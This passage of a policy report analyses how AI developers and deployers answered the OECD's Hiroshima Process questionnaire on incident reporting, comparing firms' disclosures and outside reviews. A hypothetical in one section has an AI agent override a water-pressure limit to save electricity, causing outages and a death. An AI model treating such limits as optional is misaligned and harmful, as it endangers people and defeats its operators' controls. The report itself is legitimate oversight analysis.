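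Question 13, which replaced 2h, is also less detailed. It lists three practices, which are monitoring after deployment, analysing root causes to learn from them, and emergency controls for AI agents. Question 12, on managing vulnerabilities, lists 11, from testing patches to notifying regulators, probably because computer security has decades of established routine. In the Word version of the form, question 13 lacks the asterisk that marks required answers, although the OECD's general rule is that submitters must answer every question.

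The new roles matter too, because deployers often see harm first. In the Lyon case, the nurses knew about the wrong doses before the developer did. Yet the OECD recommends question 3, on receiving and sharing reports, only for model developers and application developers, though a hospital may answer it where relevant. The questions recommended for hospitals include those on using incident reports, responding to incidents and keeping records. A hospital could therefore answer all of its recommended questions without explaining whom it tells when something goes wrong.

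The effort to attract small and medium-sized firms may produce more descriptions of incident handling without adding much capacity to handle incidents. According to the ministry's guide, a Canadian government toolkit for small firms that deploy AI lists Action 2 of the code, which covers monitoring systems and handling incidents after deployment, among the actions that are especially hard for them. A company of eight people may have no incident log and no one to keep one, though its report would at least show customers that it has no log.

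Almost all of the questionnaire's coverage of agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, is new. In question 2, the OECD asks whether organisations look for risks specific to these systems, including risks from agents interacting. Question 13 covers the ability to interrupt an agent or revoke its authority. In question 14, submitters list their controls, such as limits on what an agent can do and logs of its actions. Those logs would be valuable evidence after an accident. The OECD does not ask whether an agent has ever exceeded its limits or whether anyone has had to interrupt one or revoke its authority.

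In version 2.0 of the questionnaire, the OECD invites submitters to give their size and to estimate the staff time and annual expense of their compliance activities, but it still does not ask how many incidents they had.

### A serious incident on a correctly completed form

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that controls pumps for water companies. On 9 July 2026, at a utility in Osaka, the agent overrides a pressure limit to save electricity. Two pumping stations shut down for 31 hours, a clinic cannot run its dialysis machines, and a patient dies. The developer's engineers find that version 3.2 of the agent had begun to treat pressure limits as optional, and the company withdraws that version on 11 July. The death makes this a serious incident under the OECD's definition.

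The developer files its report at the end of August. It answers honestly and completely:

- In 2.B it writes: "We review incident reports every month, including those from other companies. We can withdraw a faulty update within 48 hours."
- In 3 it ticks "both receiving and sharing", and in 3A it marks public authorities and business customers as having access when relevant.
- In 3D it writes: "We share descriptions of faults, affected versions and recommended fixes."
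- In 13 it ticks monitoring, root-cause analysis and emergency controls for agents.
- In 14.A it ticks limits on the agent's actions, human oversight and logging.
- In 23A it writes: "We log every incident. If someone dies, we inform the board the same day."

A Canadian official responsible for water safety could learn from this report that the developer keeps a log and tells its board about deaths, but not that anyone had died. The official would therefore have no particular reason to ask whether agents from other suppliers also treat pressure limits as advisory. The report also omits the date, utility, version number and cause, even though the developer answered every question.

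The developer could volunteer more in the optional box for comments and documentation at the end of several sections. It could write there that its agent had contributed to a death in July and link to a public account, which in practice would be a report it had already published elsewhere. It would have to leave out anything that identified the patient, and anything that its contract with the utility or a police investigation kept confidential. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* describes a separate format for incidents, which the developer could use for an account that it could give only to governments, in confidence, but the questionnaire does not require anyone to use it.

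The developer's attestation of accuracy is still true if it leaves the comment box empty. Even if it never told a Japanese authority about the death, it could probably defend ticking "Reporting to regulatory authorities as relevant" in 3C by arguing that it had considered no authority relevant. Its answer in 23A is riskier because it is more specific. If the board had heard nothing for a month and someone inside the company told the OECD, the OECD would have grounds to delist the company.

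## What OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon reported

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all answered the OECD's 2025 questionnaire. All five said they use incident reports to identify risks (item 1d), a question that allowed only a yes or no answer. Their answers to the free-text items differ, chiefly on keeping records of incidents (4d), sharing information about risks and incidents (4e), and telling others about incidents and reporting them publicly (4f). The OECD published the first reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on 15 April 2025, Google's on 18 April and Amazon's on 31 October.

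### OpenAI's list of channels

According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company logs and tracks "significant reported incidents". Its records include investigation notes, a review of causes and corrective actions, and lessons for the teams concerned. It keeps them for internal audits and as evidence for ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two sets of security requirements that outside auditors check, so those auditors may see some of the records. OpenAI did not explain what makes an incident significant, so it is unclear whether the company would log a near miss or an injury to a single user.

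OpenAI said it shares incident information with its own security, privacy, legal and product teams, and with customers and partners, whom it contacts directly, for example through its support service for business customers. It discloses vulnerabilities through a coordinated procedure and "occasionally" publishes a blog post, such as an account of what went wrong. It also exchanges information with industry groups, civil society partners and research forums "when appropriate". It chooses the channel based on severity and what the recipients need, but it gave no severity scale or time limit.

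Item 4f is narrower, because it concerns AI incidents alone. OpenAI answered "Yes" and named four routes:

- direct contact with business customers, partners or researchers;
- regulatory or legal disclosures, "where required";
- public posts about incidents with a broader impact;
- voluntary initiatives, such as sharing the results of simulated attacks.

The last route has little to do with incidents, since a simulated attack is a test. The third is vague because OpenAI's examples of incidents with a broader impact are "major system updates or safety concerns", and a system update is not normally an incident.

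In its answer to 4f, OpenAI mentioned reporting to regulators only "where required", meaning where a law already obliges it to. It would have to make those disclosures even if the Hiroshima code did not exist. It went somewhat further under 3b, on sharing the results of risk evaluations, where it wrote that it passes "certain insights" about malicious use of its products to industry peers, industry groups and "relevant authorities", and did not mention a legal duty. Under 1h, it named one such recipient, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US non-profit that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, including OpenAI's reports of confirmed material.

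In the Lyon case, a developer that followed OpenAI's answers would tell the hospital about the dosing error, because the hospital is its customer. It would tell the French authorities if French law required it to. The health ministry in Ottawa would probably learn of the error only if the developer decided the impact was broad enough for a public post.

OpenAI named no AI incident in its answers to 4d, 4e or 4f, but it linked to accounts of real events under 4g, where the OECD asks about sharing research and best practices. One is a post about a covert Iranian influence operation that OpenAI disrupted, and two others are periodic threat reports from October 2024 and February 2025. In all of these, OpenAI caught outsiders misusing its models. Such cases can count as AI incidents under the OECD's definition if they lead to harm, and publishing them is useful to other developers. But a company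 risks less by publishing a case in which it stopped a wrongdoer than one in which its own product failed, and these links don't show how OpenAI handles cases of product failure.

### Anthropic's references to its website

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly refers readers to the Transparency Hub, a part of the company's website that describes how it meets its voluntary commitments. For 4d, on records, the report cites a passage headed "Post-Deployment Monitoring", and for 4e and 4f it cites "Information Sharing on Risks and Threats". The answer to 4f adds only that Anthropic, as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, had signed an agreement to make it easier to share information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances". That list does not include incidents, although developers often discover vulnerabilities because of them.

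Anthropic's answers therefore depend on what the website contained. In a version of the Hub dated 28 August 2025, four months after the report, Anthropic described under "Post-Deployment Monitoring" how people could report problems. Outsiders could use a form for security flaws, join private bounty programmes or write to an email address for safety issues. Employees had three channels, including an emergency alert system for incidents that involve potentially harmful uses of its services. This answers 1e and 1f well but not 4d, where the OECD asked whether the company documents what it does after someone reports an incident. Anthropic very probably keeps some kind of log, since it has an emergency alert and response system, but it did not say so there.

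Under information sharing, Anthropic listed its membership of the Forum, collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, partnerships with academic researchers, work with domain experts, and global engagement on child safety and election integrity. It listed the two government bodies because they test its models independently, and did not say that it sends them incident reports. It also did not mention telling customers or the public about incidents. Neither the OECD report nor these passages of the Hub named a specific incident.

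Answering by reference can be reasonable. Anthropic explained that its voluntary commitments overlap considerably, and it labelled each passage of the Hub with the commitments it addresses, so that one text can cover both the Hiroshima code and the pledges companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A company that maintains a single description is also less likely to contradict itself. But the website can change while the report on the OECD's site stays the same. By July 2026 Anthropic had shortened the heading named in its 2025 report to "Information Sharing on Risks" and changed the text under it. Someone who wants to know what Anthropic told the OECD in April 2025 has to find an old copy of the web page.

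### Google's one example

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) comes closest to citing an actual incident in answer to question 4f. Google wrote that it had "shared public information on incidents and mitigations" on its company blog, The Keyword, and linked to an example. It also pointed to Google Cloud Service Health, a public page where it reports disruptions to its cloud services.

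The answer gives no date, product, cause or harm for the example, so a reader learns only that an account of an incident exists and where to find it. That is still more than a description of procedure. The status page has limited relevance because it covers service disruptions. Engineers call an hour-long cloud outage an incident, but it is an AI incident in the OECD's sense only if an AI system led to harm. A dosing assistant that gave the wrong doses while staying online might never appear on the page.

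Google answered "Yes" to the question about records, then wrote mostly about its ability to respond to incidents. It says it has "mature incident management and crisis response capabilities", a phrase that appears three times in its report, and that it uses what it learns to look for risks. The only records it described under 4d are central repositories that trace where models and data came from. These would help an engineer find out which version of a model was running on the day of an accident, but they are not a log of accidents, though Google may well keep one.

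Of the five companies, only Google explained its "yes" to 1d, in the optional comments at the end of section 1. It described thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, other user feedback, bounties for people who find flaws in its AI products, and a security team that monitors its services around the clock. Most of this concerns reports about Google's own products. Google addressed reports "shared by other organizations", which 1d also covers, in one sentence about the same Frontier Model Forum agreement that Anthropic cited. Google mentioned the agreement four times, under different items, and its answer to 4e is mainly about the agreement.

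The rest of Google's answer to 4e doesn't fit the question well. Google wrote that it shares information with other stakeholders "as appropriate", and gave as an example the scores it had submitted for a Gemini model to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that rates how openly developers describe their models. Customers can learn about a company's habits from a transparency score, but not about a fault. In its answers to 4d, 4e and 4f, Google did not mention telling a government, a regulator or an affected customer about an incident.

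### Microsoft's response procedure

Microsoft described how it handles incidents in the first section of its report, on identifying risks. There, Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) follows a concern from the first message to the last review, under item 1e:

1. A researcher reports a concern through the portal of the Microsoft Security Response Center, or an employee raises it, anonymously if they wish.
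2. Expert teams assess it.
3. If it warrants an incident response, specialists bring the right teams together and manage the search for causes, the repair and the "communication".
4. Afterwards Microsoft typically carries out a postmortem, a review meant to turn what it learned into lasting improvements.

The procedure comes from ordinary software. Microsoft explained that its rules for secure development have included a phase for handling unforeseen problems for two decades, and that it now applies the same infrastructure to AI. This helps because a company that has handled security flaws for twenty years has staff who know how to respond in an emergency. But a security portal is built for people who look for flaws, and the nurses in Lyon were not looking for one. Microsoft partly met this problem by requiring its product teams to collect user feedback, deal with issues that arise after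 release, and build feedback tools into the products.

Microsoft did not explain under 1e who receives the "communication" in this procedure, the part most relevant to Action 4. It could be a notice to every affected customer, a call to a regulator or an email to the researcher who reported the flaw. Microsoft's answers to 1d, 1e and 1f name no particular incident. They describe rewards for people who report problems, including bounties that Microsoft has extended to AI products and public thanks at BlueHat, its security conference.

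### Amazon's report on its Nova models

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers the Nova models, which Amazon builds and sells through its cloud business. Amazon said it uses AI across many of its businesses, and it included examples from them where it considered them relevant. The narrower scope makes the report easier to interpret than one about a whole company, but the answers may not apply to other Amazon AI systems, such as one used in a warehouse.

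Amazon's answer to 4f consists of two sentences and a reference to its safety framework for frontier models. Amazon wrote that it takes "a structured approach" to sharing incident-related information and uses several channels and partnerships to "share insights about incidents, emerging risks, and mitigation strategies" with "relevant stakeholders". It did not identify the channels or the stakeholders in those sentences. An insight about an incident may also contain much less information than a report of it. For example, "Check the units when you change a converter" is an insight, but it omits which converter, version and hospital were involved.

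The OECD also asked, in question 4f, whether each company publicly reports information about incidents. OpenAI and Google answered that they do, at least sometimes. Amazon did not answer directly. Its answer to 4e is similarly general. It mentions "reporting and notification mechanisms" and cross-industry collaboration, then refers readers to other documents for detail. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's whole submission at 23 pages, so the brevity on incidents is not due to a short report.

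Amazon again answered "Yes" to the question about records. It described procedures for sorting, escalating, checking and resolving reported issues, and said its teams share information about abuse to track patterns. It did not describe the records themselves, though tracking patterns requires them.

The most concrete passage, under 1e, concerns security. Amazon said that its automated defences detect and mitigate millions of threats a day, that its analysts follow dozens of groups of attackers, and that it shares information about threats "with other providers and government agencies". Of the five companies' statements about giving information to governments without mentioning a legal duty, this is the clearest. But Amazon was describing the routine exchange of warnings among companies and agencies that defend computer networks, which would cover an attack on a server but probably not a model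 that gives a patient a wrong dose. Under 1f, Amazon said it shares findings and learns from others through the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI (a non-profit with members from industry and civil society) and events run by the US standards agency NIST.

### The first-round answers compared

The table sorts the 2025 answers by who receives information, what they receive and when. The Anthropic entries also include relevant passages from its Transparency Hub as of August 2025. The Microsoft entries cover only section 1 of the questionnaire, and a dash marks subjects that belong mainly to section 4.

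| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses incident reports (1d) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal records | Logs, reviews, audit evidence | Not mentioned | "Yes", but no incident log described | Postmortems | "Yes", with procedures for handling reports |
| Peers | Industry peers and groups | Frontier Model Forum | Frontier Model Forum | – | Other providers, industry forums |
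| Customers | Business customers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned separately from the public | – | Not mentioned |
| Home government | "Relevant authorities"; legal disclosures "where required"; US institute, for testing | US institute, for testing | Not mentioned | – | "Government agencies", on security threats |
| Foreign governments | UK institute, for testing; otherwise no country specified | UK institute, for testing | UK institute, through working groups | – | No country specified, on security threats |
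| Researchers | Yes, when appropriate | Academic partners, for evaluation | Stanford index, on transparency | – | Academic partners, for research |
| Public | Occasional posts | Not mentioned | Blog and cloud status page | – | No direct answer |
| What they receive | Accounts of incidents, vulnerabilities, insights into misuse | Threats, vulnerabilities, capability advances | The same three; incidents and repairs on the blog | – | "Insights" about incidents; threat information |
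| When | Depends on severity; no deadline | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | – | Not mentioned |
| Particular incident cited | None in 4d to 4f; misuse cases in 4g | None | One, by link | None in 1d to 1f | None in 4d to 4f |

"Not mentioned" means that a company's answer left out a practice, which the company may still follow. Since 2018, for example, EU data protection law has required companies to notify a regulator of personal data breaches, usually within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Google and Anthropic serve users in the EU and have to comply, yet neither mentioned regulators in its incident answers. Perhaps their staff saw no need to list legal duties on a form about voluntary conduct.

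Some answers also omit information that the company gives elsewhere in the same report. When the OECD asked under 1f whether OpenAI could receive incident reports from third parties, OpenAI referred back to an answer about testing. That answer mentions a bounty programme for security researchers, but not the disclosure policy or the feedback form for unexpected model behaviour that OpenAI had just listed under 1e. Anyone who scored 1f alone would miss the form, which is the channel an ordinary user would need. Similarly, Amazon reports its sharing with government agencies under 1e, not under 4e or 4f.

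### The second round

As of 30 November 2026, the OECD's *Browse Reports* page lists second reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The OECD published all three on 2 October 2026, with Anthropic's filed under the second quarter of the year and the other two under the third. The answers described above date from April 2025, so the newer reports are the better source for these companies' current positions and for checking whether they mention any 2026 incident.

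Google has probably reported again too. The list has a US entry for the second quarter of 2026 with no organisation's name. A US entry from the first round is also unnamed, and its date, 18 April 2025, is the date of Google's first report. The page most likely fails to display Google's name in both places, but the list alone does not prove this.

The OECD lists only one report from Amazon, from October 2025. Amazon had pledged to report under version 2.0, and under the 12-month rule its next report was due by the end of October 2026. A backlog at the OECD is a possible but weak explanation for the lack of a second report, because the OECD published four other organisations' fourth-quarter reports between 2 and 19 November. If Amazon is late, that would not be unusual. OpenAI and Microsoft first reported in mid-April 2025, and their second reports fall in a quarter that began in July 2026,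 though the OECD was replacing the form when their 12 months ran out.

The new form requires more specific answers than some companies gave in 2025. All the companies now have to explain how they use incident reports after deployment, instead of just answering "yes" to 1d. Amazon, which referred to unnamed "relevant stakeholders", would have to tick recipients on a list. A company that answered as Anthropic did in 2025 could still refer readers to its website in the free-text boxes, but it would also have to indicate whether it receives reports, shares them, does both or does neither.

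The OECD's list of recipients separates public authorities from supervisory authorities such as data protection regulators, but it does not separate a company's own government from foreign ones. An American developer that reports only to the US government would tick the same box as one that also reports to the French, Canadian and Japanese governments, so even a complete answer might not show whether a company reports abroad. A government could learn from the answer whether to expect a warning only if the company explained this in its own words.

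IT Brief Australia, a trade publication, reported that Microsoft took part in the informal OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0. Consulting submitters makes sense because they know best which questions they found confusing, but Microsoft's involvement means that at least one company answering the questions also helped write them.

Anthropic's website partly shows how its position developed, although it is not the company's 2026 report. In the Hub's version of 23 July 2026, Anthropic still gave the Forum as its first example of information sharing, and added that the Forum had announced plans to share with a wider range of outside parties. It still listed the British and American institutes as testers. The largest addition is the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which covers Anthropic's response to safety incidents, among other things. Anthropic wrote it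 to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and other regulatory requirements. On this evidence, a state law led Anthropic to publish a document on incident response that was not in its first report to the OECD.

### Common ground and differences

The Frontier Model Forum is the only body for exchanging information that all five companies mentioned in their 2025 reports. Anthropic and Google cited its information-sharing agreement in answer to the incident questions. Amazon described it as a place to share findings and best practices, and OpenAI and Microsoft mentioned it in connection with standards and guidance. For Anthropic and Google at least, the most definite commitment to share information was to other AI developers.

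OpenAI and Amazon also gave nearly the same reason for withholding information. OpenAI wrote of "balancing transparency with security and confidentiality obligations", and Amazon of balancing "the need for transparency with security considerations". The concern is legitimate because a detailed account of how someone defeated a safeguard can help the next attacker. But neither company explained who decides what to share, or gave an example of something it had decided to publish or withhold. Security can justify withholding details of an unrepaired flaw, but it is a weak reason to withhold information about a wrong dose once the developer has withdrawn the faulty update.

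The companies' answers differ most clearly in how much a reader can check. Google's claim to have published accounts of incidents is easy to check because it supplied a link. OpenAI's claim that it tells business customers is harder to check, but a customer who was harmed by a fault and heard nothing would have evidence against it. Amazon's "structured approach" could describe almost any conduct. Anthropic's answer can be checked only in part, because outsiders do not see what companies share with each other under the Forum agreement.

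The companies also differ in whom they put first. OpenAI gave most prominence to business customers, which makes sense because it sells to them and can reach them through existing support channels. Google stressed public posts, and Amazon stressed defending networks. Each company seems to have described channels it already had for other purposes, such as customer support, service outages, security flaws or the fight against child abuse. An AI incident that fits one of these channels will probably reach somebody outside the company. The dosing error in Lyon doesn't fit easily into any of them except customer support, where the customer already knew about the error.

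OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon did not give a number of incidents, a deadline for telling anyone or a level of harm at which they would notify a government. None of the four described warning foreign governments about AI incidents, though they may do so through embassies, safety institutes or local subsidiaries that answer to local regulators. In 2025 the OECD did not ask them to distinguish between governments, and they did not do so on their own.

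## What the other organisations reported, and how reviewers judged the reports

The five large American developers account for 9 of the 60 reports on the OECD's list at the end of November 2026, if both unnamed entries are Google's. The other 51 came from 39 organisations, including Japanese telecoms companies, French start-ups, a consultancy with fewer than ten staff and a preparatory school in South Korea. Many of these organisations build products on other companies' models, which changes how they read a question about sharing incidents.

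### Who reported in each round

| Country | First round (2025) | Version 2.0 (to 30 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Without the ten French reports, the second round would have had 25 reports, the same as the first. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, which probably explains much of the increase. No organisation from Britain or Italy has reported in either round, although Italy held the presidency when the OECD drafted the questionnaire.

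Sixteen of the 25 first-round submitters reported again, counting Google. Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks were among the nine that did not. The 19 newcomers include Cohere, a Canadian company that trains its own models, and several companies whose main business isn't AI, such as the advertising firm Criteo and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. An operator like RATP is a useful addition because its staff and passengers could notice a harmful failure before the model's developer did.

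Of the 55 organisations on the OECD's list of pledges, 20 had reported by the end of November. Those that had not included Amazon, Mistral AI, the French agent developer H Company and the consultancy Capgemini. Mistral AI was in the task force that helped to shape the original questionnaire, as was Meta, which has neither pledged nor reported. Bogen and colleagues found in January 2026 that fewer than half of the task force's 17 organisations had submitted a report. For incident sharing, a missing report from a model developer matters more than one from a start-up, because a fault in a Mistral model could affect the products of every company that builds on it.

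Bogen and colleagues found that the OECD's eligibility rules appeared to exclude organisations in 13 countries from taking part, even though those countries' governments belong to the Friends Group. The 13 include Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates.

### How companies that build on other firms' models answered

A company that sells a model to thousands of customers can warn all of them about a fault, but a customer that builds on the model sees only its own product and often cannot inspect the model underneath. Bogen and colleagues found that niche application providers and advisory firms often have limited visibility into their suppliers, which makes some of the OECD's questions hard for them to answer.

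The Japanese telecoms group NTT researches its own small language models, but it wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that its systems integrate existing foundation models, which it was not training further at the time. Many of its answers concern retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using a customer's own documents. When the OECD asked in item 4f whether it shares information about incidents with others, NTT answered that it planned to share cases at liaison meetings within the NTT Group. OpenAI had interpreted the same question as being about customers, regulators and the public.

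NTT is a large group of companies, so sharing cases internally could prevent some repeated mistakes, but governments and other companies would learn nothing from those meetings. Under 4e, NTT named government, industry, academic institutions and "other AI providers as appropriate" as outside recipients. It used the same sentence to answer 4g, on research and best practices, so a reader cannot tell whether NTT sends these recipients accounts of failures or research findings.

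NTT was clearer about its records. It documents reported incidents and their root causes, and uses the documents to prevent a recurrence. It also acknowledged that, as of April 2025, it still only planned to set up a help desk for each project to take reports of malfunctions.

KDDI, a rival telecoms company, treated AI incidents as part of cybersecurity. According to its transparency report (2025), it shares information about incidents with public institutions and industry associations through established frameworks, "regardless of whether they pertain to advanced AI systems". This is sensible for a network operator, which already has channels to public bodies. But as with Amazon's exchange of security warnings, staff might not think to use those channels to report a chatbot that gave dangerous advice when no attacker was involved.

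KDDI uses AI models and also develops them through ELYZA, which it owns. It mentioned ELYZA in its answers on training data and copyright but not in those on incidents. Its only statement about records was that it had "a risk management system to conduct these processes".

Salesforce sells business software with AI features that run on models it hosts itself and on external ones. In its transparency report (2025), the company answered 4f by pointing to web pages about service availability, courses on its training site and security advisories. One of the courses is about managing critical incidents, not disclosing them. Salesforce also wrote that it reviews each reported incident against its Acceptable Use Policy and keeps logs of the review. That policy sets rules for customers, so the procedure is better suited to incidents in which a customer misuses the software than to those in which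 the software harms a customer.

Salesforce's answer to 4g is more promising. The company belongs to several Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, whose members exchange warnings about security threats. Its main ones serve the financial sector and the retail and hospitality sector. Members already share information about cyberattacks roughly as developers should share information about AI risks under Action 4. Salesforce did not say whether it uses the centres to share information about AI failures unrelated to security.

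Salesforce also described Audit Trail, a product feature that logs what an AI agent did, why, and which data influenced it. The customer's administrators can read the log, so when an agent causes harm, the customer may hold some of the best evidence. Salesforce and the customer would both need to contribute to a good incident report.

The questions were a poor fit for some submitters. Bogen and colleagues found that TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, yet its report runs to 43 pages. The German consultancy Data Privacy and AI filed a nine-page report outlining how it advises clients, which is even further from an incident report than a developer's description of its own procedures.

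None of this helps much when a company has to report a fault up the supply chain. Suppose the underlying model, rather than a faulty unit converter, had caused the wrong doses in Lyon. The maker of the medical assistant would have needed to tell the model's developer, which could then have warned its other customers. Of NTT, KDDI and Salesforce, only NTT mentioned other AI providers in its answers on sharing incidents, and it did not say whether these included its suppliers.

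Version 2.0 of the OECD's form partly covers such warnings. Question 3A lists "supply-chain partners" among the recipients, and submitters have to specify which ones. The examples given are cloud and data providers, so a company that reports faults to its model supplier would have to think to add that supplier.

### Broad descriptions and few numbers

The OECD published its own review, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the 20 reports then available, covering all seven sections of the questionnaire. The review therefore omits Amazon and the other late submitters. It combines the organisations' own, unverified answers.

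The review was encouraging about incidents. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the findings, reports that companies were supplementing board-level oversight and specialist committees with incident response plans, industry collaborations and "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". The last finding deserves caution because these were the first reports under the framework, so there was no earlier round to compare them with. A company's statement that it is willing to share lessons is also much weaker evidence than a lesson it has shared, and the reports of NTT, KDDI and Salesforce contain hardly any accounts of particular failures.

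According to the same summary, part of the reason is that companies that sell to consumers tend to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. NTT, for instance, said it gives test results to the customers concerned. A hospital might therefore hear from its supplier about a fault that is never made public. But a health ministry or another hospital with the same software might not hear about it, because neither is a party to that contract.

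The study by Bogen and colleagues, for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is more critical and draws on more kinds of evidence. They read 24 of the first-round submissions, all but a late one from the Indian IT company Infosys. They also received 110 responses to a survey of the wider AI community and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, civil society representatives, and practitioners from major developers and deployers.

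The reviewers found that most answers were high-level and hard to verify, even the relatively detailed ones. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or piloting, though NTT did label its help desk as a plan. Organisations also gave little quantitative evidence. For example, they described safety tests but rarely provided error rates or other results that would let readers judge whether the tests worked.

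The missing figures on incidents include how many were reported, how long staff took to respond and how often the same fault recurred. Without them, readers cannot compare KDDI's risk management system with Microsoft's postmortems. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questionnaire, because many items asked whether an organisation did something but not exactly what it did. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a commentary for the news service MLex, also attributed the wide variance between reports partly to the unstructured form.

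But the form does not explain everything. Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, despite having the capacity to give more, and referred readers to their own published documents. Smaller organisations more often answered in the report itself. About a third of the submissions used links extensively. The appendix by Bogen and colleagues lists Anthropic's report at 10 pages and Microsoft's at 60, but length is a poor guide to content.

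The study's 110 survey respondents came from LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so they are not a representative sample, and researchers were the largest group. None of the 23 survey questions mentions incidents. The study is therefore good evidence that the answers were vague in general, but it does not show whether regulators or customers had looked for information about incidents and failed to find it. Brookings disclosed that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors, and that one author had since joined Amazon Web Services. These ties are less worrying because the study's findings did not favour large companies.

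### Why submitters object to ranking

The interviews by Ema and colleagues help explain why so few companies volunteered specifics. The researchers spoke to people from seven Japanese and four American companies in April and May 2025, usually for 30 to 45 minutes each. The University of Tokyo's *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), a July presentation, also lists Anthropic. All 12 companies have at least 250 employees, the OECD's threshold for a large company, so the findings reveal little about start-ups or small consultancies.

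The interviewees had five audiences in mind: international bodies, policymakers and regulators, business partners, the general public, and their own staff. They hoped to win trust, influence regulation, clarify contracts, strengthen their brand or get departments to work together. Ema and colleagues do not list warning others about a fault among these motives. A company that wants to look trustworthy to a regulator will naturally describe its response team before the accidents that team handled.

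This also explains why a sample ranking drew strong objections when the researchers presented it at their Tokyo meeting. Most of the interviewees attended, along with Japanese officials and academic experts. Ema and colleagues concluded that simplistic scores could weaken the incentive to take part, and that the reports should count as a "credit for transparency efforts". The OECD similarly noted in its summary that participants feared a ranking would penalise honesty.

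That fear is reasonable for incidents, since the companies with the most thorough logs could rank worst. But the objection came at least partly from companies that stood to be ranked. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies may also resist closer comparison when it would expose gaps in their practices.

Even if the objection is right, it only rules out publishing incident figures company by company. The OECD could publish a single total for all submitters, or governments could receive each company's figures in confidence. Neither option would produce a league table, although both would require companies to count incidents the same way.

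The two research teams differ on how to make the reports more credible. Ema and colleagues would prefer to leave external audits to mechanisms outside the Hiroshima process, to avoid discouraging organisations from volunteering. Bogen and colleagues want submitters to disclose in the report which parts an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what findings. Their approach would be more useful for incident handling, because an auditor could confirm that a log exists and that staff followed the procedure, and the company could publish that conclusion without revealing any patient's details.

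### What the reports have been good for

The best-supported benefit of reporting is internal coordination. Submitters told both the OECD and the Tokyo researchers that preparing a report made technical, legal and executive teams talk to one another and clarified who was responsible for what. This could well improve incident handling. For example, if customer support, the security team and the lawyers each keep their own list of complaints, someone has to find that out before answering a question about records. However, none of the three studies tested whether submitters became quicker or better at dealing with incidents, and several Japanese companies said that explaining the exercise to other departments was a significant challenge.

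The second benefit is peer learning, since companies can read how others organise their work and copy it. The OECD's summary recommends regular workshops for exchanging good practices. NTT seems to favour the idea in principle. In the University of Tokyo's *Practical AI Governance from the Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), a flyer for the researchers' handbook, NTT calls AI risk management "not a competitive area but a collaborative one". However, a competitor reading the published reports could copy NTT's practice of recording root causes but would not learn any of the causes NTT had found.

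The framework has also given companies in 11 countries a common set of questions, which did not exist before 2025. MLex reported from Paris around the time of the launch that Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere, saw value in that but doubted how actionable voluntary commitments would be in the long term. Cohere filed its own report in 2026. The OECD's summary goes further and describes a cultural shift in which transparency is becoming the norm. The participation figures support that claim modestly at best, because more than a third of the first submitters did not return and the whole net increase came from France. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

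Regular reporting could still become a basis for sharing incidents, because submitters already have a contact at the OECD and someone responsible for the answers. As a small step in this direction, Bogen and colleagues suggested that organisations could update their reports after major changes, including a "major incident", instead of on a rigid schedule. Other governments could then have inferred from the date of an update that something had happened and asked the company about it, even if the update left out all confidential details. When the OECD announced version 2.0 four months later, it invited organisations to update their reports annually and did not mention updates after an incident.

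## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Anthropic and Google cited the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement in their answers to the OECD. The agreement is a private arrangement between six American companies, and it mainly covers dangers that could lead to an incident.

### Who belongs and who signed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* list. Each member has one seat on the board. The organisation is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

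To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) at scale. It also needs a track record on safety and a clear intention to contribute. The maker of the medical assistant in the Lyon example would probably not meet the scale requirement.

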